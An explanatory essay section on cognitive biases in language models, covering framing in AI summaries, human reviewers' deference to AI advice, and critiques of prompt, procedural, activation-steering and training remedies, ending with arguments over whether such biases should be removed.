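Many organisations have a person check a model's decisions. If that person reads the model's summary of a case instead of the file, the summary can add framing that the file doesn't have. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases, for example from neutral to negative. People also add framing when they summarise, but *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 models with human writers and often found more framing in the models' news summaries.

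Alessa and colleagues also had 70 people read either product reviews or models' summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes of framing, so the 32-point gap does not measure the effect of a typical summary. The models were also small or old, and the largest open one was Gemma 3 27B. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), the most common framing change for product reviews was from positive to neutral, which would hardly encourage people to buy.

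An admissions officer has more at stake than a shopper and may read a summary more carefully, but careful reading can't recover information missing from the summary.

Reviewers may also defer to the recommendation itself. Wilson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI that favoured particular racial groups. *BiasLab* (2026), summarising the study, reports that people selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, but selected all groups at equal rates without AI. These reviewers didn't correct the bias, and their participation could make a biased process look supervised. Each choice might have seemed reasonable on its own, because the pattern appears only across many decisions.

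The reviewers may still have been rational. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) argues that using good information is not a bias, even when it sometimes leads to a mistake. He discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who told participants that an AI was 85% accurate at predicting students' results when its real accuracy was about 60%. People with the AI's advice did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues called anchoring bias. But people with the advice did better when the AI was right, and overall the advice made little difference. Someone who believes that advice is 85% accurate should usually follow it.

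Collins thinks people give an AI's advice too little weight more often than too much. He cites a 2024 analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if a model is right in 85% of yes-or-no decisions and a reviewer reverses a fifth of them at random, accuracy would fall to 71% (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 15%).

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore make decisions worse. Reviewers need to know which answers to doubt, and the model's stated reasons are a poor guide when they omit what influenced the answer. Asking the model the same question in different words, as a clinician could in the surgery case, is a better guide.

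## Reducing the patterns, and whether they should be reduced

Rewording a question and asking it again can expose a bias and can also keep it from determining the outcome. Researchers have tried many other remedies, which act at four points.

| Where the remedy acts | Examples | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Warnings, rewriting, considering options side by side | Any user |
| Procedure | Shuffling the options, asking in both wordings, averaging | Anyone who can run the model several times |
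| Activations | Subtracting a pattern associated with a bias | Anyone with access to the model's internals |
| Training | Further training on examples of unbiased answers | The developer, or anyone who can retrain an open model |

A change of procedure leaves each answer as biased as before, but limits how much a single answer can decide.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is a warning. Sumita and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare pairs of texts, and told them that 80% of people preferred one text. GPT-3.5 sided with the supposed majority, whichever text it favoured, in 52% of pairs. A sentence telling the model to be aware of the bandwagon effect cut this to 26%, and cut GPT-4's rate from 21% to 14%. A similar warning about order had almost no effect. GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself in about 24% of pairs when the texts swapped places, and GPT-4 in about 15%. Perhaps a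 model can disregard a sentence about the majority more easily than the order in which it reads the texts. Whoever writes the warning also has to know which bias to name.

Other instructions draw the model's attention to what triggers the bias. Kraishan had models restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested it, but only by about a tenth on average, and five questions are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057). Across all six biases, reasoning models were slightly more biased than comparable models without reasoning, though chance could explain the difference.

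People can also correct a bias by considering similar decisions together. *Mimicry without understanding* tried this with the coin flips described earlier, in which reports of other people's choices influenced the model. When the model answered all six bets at once, the reports made a clear difference only for the bet with equal gains and losses. That bet is worth nothing on average, so copying other people's choice did not reduce the model's expected winnings. Assigning a role seems to help less, since telling models to act as rational investors produced only modest improvements.

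A model can also consider the opposite wording before it settles on an answer. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) applied this to stereotypes, where the effect of wording depends on the group. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a bias score of 2.1 on questions about disability with neutral or favourable wording and 29.5 with unfavourable wording. The method gives the model the question in the other wording, then has it write guidelines for a fair answer and revise its first answer. On average across eight small models, this cut the gap between wordings by 92%, while some other debiasing prompts widened it. But the questions didn't contain enough information for an answer, so a model that always replied "unknown" would have closed the gap completely.

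The surest way to reduce one of these patterns is to remove its trigger from the prompt. A company that uses a model to grade texts can leave out earlier scores, which *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* calls the direct way to avoid exposure. But somebody has to decide what counts as a trigger. GPT-4 made that decision when it rewrote its own admissions prompts, and it sometimes dropped facts that might have mattered.

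### Self-adaptive debiasing

*Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides the rewriting into three steps. The model splits the prompt into sentences and marks any that could introduce a bias, identifies the type of bias, and rewrites the prompt to remove it. It repeats these steps until it finds no more biased sentences, then answers the question.

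To test this method, the researchers added up to three sentences to questions about finance, health and law. In one, they claimed that 70% of all the questions had a particular answer, which was always wrong for the question at hand. In another, they claimed that most people favoured the wrong answer. In the third, they threatened severe punishment for choosing one answer, which was in fact the right one, if it turned out to be wrong, and none for the opposite mistake. The table gives average accuracy over four conditions, three with one sentence each and one with all three together.

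| | No remedy | Single rewrite | Three steps, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, finance | 49.4% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3.5, health | 26.9% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5, law | 55.8% | 48.3% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o, finance | 61.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o, health | 32.3% | 86.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, law | 50.0% | 90.8% | 94.0% |

For GPT-4o, a single rewrite achieved most of the gain. The extra steps mattered more for GPT-3.5, especially when the prompt contained all three sentences. In that condition, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the legal questions was 12.4% with a single rewrite and 78.4% with the full method. Removing the step that identifies the type of bias lowered accuracy to 63.4%. Removing the step that looks for biased sentences lowered it to 43.2% and also ended the repetition.

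These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the planted sentences always favoured the wrong answer, so ignoring them could only help. Outside the experiment, the first of these sentences would be a base rate. Suppose the evidence in a question favours answer A by odds of 3 to 2, but B is correct in 70% of such questions. By Bayes' rule, the odds for A are (3/2) × (30/70), or about 0.64, so A has only a 39% chance of being right. A model that deleted the base rate would choose A and usually be wrong. Even the threat would be a reason for caution, since it penalises only one of the two possible mistakes. A fairer test would include cues that point to the right answer and measure how much accuracy a model loses by removing them.

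### Changing the procedure

Asking in both wordings requires no judgement about which sentence is to blame. The applicant in the invented admissions example had a 71% chance of admission under one wording and a 54% chance under the other. Suppose the university now runs every file once in each wording. It accepts the model's decision if the two answers agree, and otherwise sends the file to an admissions officer. For this applicant:

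both answers admit her: 0.71 × 0.54 = 38%

both answers reject her: 0.29 × 0.46 = 13%

the answers disagree: the remaining 48% or so

Her chances no longer depend on which wording her school used, because the model is given both. A stronger applicant, with a 98% chance under one wording and 96% under the other, would go to the officer only about 6% of the time. So the officer spends most of their time on applicants for whom the model's decision is uncertain.

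Most of the disagreement about the first applicant comes from sampling, not the wording. If she had a 62.5% chance under both wordings, two runs would still disagree 47% of the time. The university doesn't need to separate the two causes, since in either case the model has no settled answer about her. The officer should read a version of the file that says how many courses she passed and failed. The officer should do this without seeing the model's answers, because reviewers tend to follow a recommendation.

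Decisions can agree and still be wrong, as when Llama 2 7B rejects nearly everyone. The procedure also covers only the triggers someone thinks to vary, and each additional trigger doubles the number of runs.

The effect of option order is easier to reduce. With ten options, ten runs are enough to put each option in each position once if the first option moves to the end after every run. Averaging the results cancels any fixed advantage of a position, but not the effect of an option's neighbours.

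Averaging works less well for anchors. In the earlier example, a model answered 110 after a high anchor and 95 after a low one, when the true value was 100. The average is close to the truth only because the anchors were about equally far above and below it, and choosing such anchors requires knowing the answer. Asking for several estimates in a single reply works even less well, since they all follow the same trigger, and Jhang found that it doesn't reliably help.

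### Changing the activations

*CogBias* tests remedies for four families of bias in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024. It first compares ordinary prompts with prompts that include a debiasing instruction. Each family of bias has its own measure, so the numbers can't be compared between rows.

| Family | Bias with ordinary prompts | Change with a debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|
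| Judgement, such as anchoring | The trigger shifts answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on average | 4.4 points worse |
| Information processing, such as the order of two texts | 30% to 66% of choices depend on order | About 1 point worse |
| Social, meaning stereotypes | 83% to 91% of answers are correct | 5.9 points better |
| Response, such as the order of survey answers | 77% to 79% of answers pick the first option | 40.5 points better |

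The 40.5-point gain may have little to do with the instruction. In the published example, the debiasing version adds a note that the order is random, but it also reorders the options. One question is whether living standards will get better, stay the same or get worse. A model that always answers "get better" picks the first option every time in the original order, and about a third of the time after shuffling. Its score would improve a great deal even though it gave the same answer wherever that option appeared.

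The decline on judgement biases is also hard to interpret. A judgement counts as accurate if it matches the answer that the same model gave without the trigger. Suppose a model estimates a project's chance of success at 70% without the trigger and 80% with it. An instruction to think carefully might lower both estimates to 60%. The trigger would then have no effect, but the answer would still count as inaccurate because it isn't 70%. Adding the same instruction to the version without the trigger would show whether the instruction increases the bias or just makes the model more cautious. The average change of −4.4 points also covers large differences between biases, from a gain of 7.7 points for the illusion of control to a loss of 21.0 for hyperbolic discounting (inconsistent impatience).

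*CogBias* next looked for the biases inside Llama and Qwen. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from a model's activations which of two kinds of prompt it had received. In their first attempt, only one kind contained a debiasing instruction. The probes were over 99% accurate even in the first of the model's 80 layers, where little processing has taken place. The researchers concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction, and redesigned the prompts so that both kinds contained guidance of the same form. One version said that mental shortcuts "typically provide efficient and reasonable answers", and the other that they "can sometimes lead to systematic errors". With these prompts, the probes averaged 97.8% accuracy.

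This still doesn't show that the probes detect bias. The two prompts give the model different instructions, and a probe could reach 97.8% by detecting whether those instructions encourage shortcuts, even if the model ignored them. The researchers had also proposed that detection of a real bias should improve in later layers, but for judgement biases the new probes averaged 99.8% over all 80 layers, so accuracy was already high in the early ones. A better test would run the model many times on one fixed prompt and check whether a probe can distinguish the runs that end in a biased answer from those that don't.

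The researchers then tried to reduce the biases by activation steering. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt, took the difference as a direction v, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering:

new activations = old activations − α × v

The strength α controls the size of the change. At the best settings, steering cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. *CogBias* also reports that Llama kept its other abilities, but the researchers tested these on 25 benchmarks at a strength of 0.1, where the cut was only 5% to 9%. Llama's largest cuts needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. In a rough preliminary check with ten elementary questions, such as what planet we live on, accuracy fell to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. A model that fails such questions may look unbiased only because it no longer gives sensible answers.

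Qwen needed stronger steering to achieve even modest reductions in two of the families. Steering against judgement biases reduced them by about 13% and lowered Qwen's scores on the 25 benchmarks by an average of 19.0 points. Its score on a medical exam fell by 50.5 points.

The researchers also steered the models in 100 random directions, and found no significant difference from the learned direction in any of the eight combinations of model and family. In three of the eight, random directions reduced bias slightly more. These results suggest that disturbing a model's activations in almost any way lowers these bias scores, which is a poor basis for a targeted remedy. Steering also had uneven effects in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026), where it reduced a style of reply linked to framing in several models, particularly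 Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, but had little effect in others.

### Changing the training

Training is the only one of these remedies that could change a model's tendencies for every user without extra instructions or runs. Most of the relevant work concerns stereotypes. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) took five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people and turned them into prompt examples, training data, or guidance for revising an answer. Revision alone and revision combined with training had the two best average ranks across three models, so it is unclear how much the training added.

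The most encouraging evidence on cognitive biases is that Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to a chosen level of risk aversion. Their result also shows why training needs a target, since they could have picked any level and the method doesn't determine which is right.

### The case against removing biases wholesale

Dentella and colleagues argue that researchers started to reduce cognitive biases in language models without asking whether they should. They question the assumption that these biases do people no good, since many are shortcuts that usually lead to satisfactory decisions. They also question whether a model without them would be neutral. Correcting a bias means choosing a standard for the corrected answer, and a model used around the world would apply that standard to people who don't share it.

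The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long defended mental shortcuts against the view that they are second-best to logic. He and his colleagues call a shortcut ecologically rational if it performs well in the environment it suits. On this view, people make errors when they use it elsewhere. A preference for the first option on a list could be an example. It works well for search results, which are already sorted by quality, but badly for job applicants listed in alphabetical order.

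According to the resource-rational account, human shortcuts are worth their errors because they save effort. A model that answers at once saves no effort by using them, so this defence doesn't apply to it. Gigerenzer's defence doesn't depend on saving effort, so it could apply to models too, but only where a shortcut works. Favouring the items listed first works for search results, but that doesn't help an employer whose model favours applicants whose names begin with A.

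Dentella and colleagues also ask why anyone should remove biases from models if people have them by nature and are unlikely to pick them up from a chatbot. Removing them matters because models now make or influence decisions about people, and an applicant can lose a place because of a model's bias whether or not she shares it. If every way of correcting a bias reflects somebody's values, so does the decision to keep it. Post-training has also already altered many of these tendencies without anyone choosing the result.

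Their strongest point is that a correction needs a standard, and how much force it has depends on the bias.

### An irrelevant anchor

An estimate of a pelican's weight should not move towards a slot machine's number, by either Bayes' rule or common sense. Someone who follows Gigerenzer might say that using nearby numbers is a good habit because they are usually relevant, but would agree that this one isn't.

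A remedy can overcorrect, since a model trained to ignore every number in its prompt would also ignore a figure from a good reference book. Jhang's pairs of prompts, which attribute the same number to a random generator or a reliable source, can test for this. A good remedy would nearly eliminate the number's influence when it comes from the random generator and preserve its influence when it comes from the reliable source.

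### A patient's reaction to framing

Dentella and colleagues defend framing with their example of survival and mortality rates. A doctor who knows the alternatives might cite the survival rate rather than the mortality rate to give a patient hope. Dentella and colleagues argue that the patient's knowledge, beliefs and circumstances matter as well as logic.

Those things matter, but they are the same under both wordings, so they can't justify a recommendation that changes with the wording. A model that advises surgery when given "90% survive" and advises against it when given "10% die" fails the patient on anyone's view. The example supports the claim that a model should be able to predict how patients react to framing, which it can do without reacting the same way.

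The model still has to put the risk into words, and there is no agreed standard for how to do it. Saying that 90 of 100 patients survive and 10 die gives the patient both descriptions. Some doctors would think this needlessly frightening for someone who has already decided on surgery, while others would think that mentioning only survival manipulates her. They disagree about honesty, kindness and the patient's right to decide for herself, and invariance can't settle that.

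### Omission bias in a moral dilemma

In Dentella and colleagues' other example, a self-driving car is about to hit three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car with omission bias stays on course. They point out that neither option is neutral, and their argument is strongest here. Suppose a model counts a death it causes by acting as w times as bad as a death it allows. It will turn only if w is less than 3. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths wants w to be 1. Someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting die might want w to be 5, and would want to correct a model with a w of 1.

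A model that answers no both to turning and to staying on course contradicts itself under any moral theory, so a developer could try to remove this part of the problem, the yes-no bias described earlier, without choosing between moral theories.

People also disagree less about the value of w in some cases than in others. In the earlier vaccine example, the disease kills twice as many children as the vaccine does, so a parent with a w above 2 refuses vaccination. But the same child faces both risks, so nobody is harmed for the benefit of others, and refusing doubles the child's chance of dying. Many people who would let the car stay on course would still want the child vaccinated.

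Somebody has to choose w for the car. A developer who trains a model to treat harmful actions and harmful omissions alike makes that choice for every user, and most users will never know. If w were set in the prompt instead, a hospital or carmaker could at least see which value it was using and defend that value to the people it affects.
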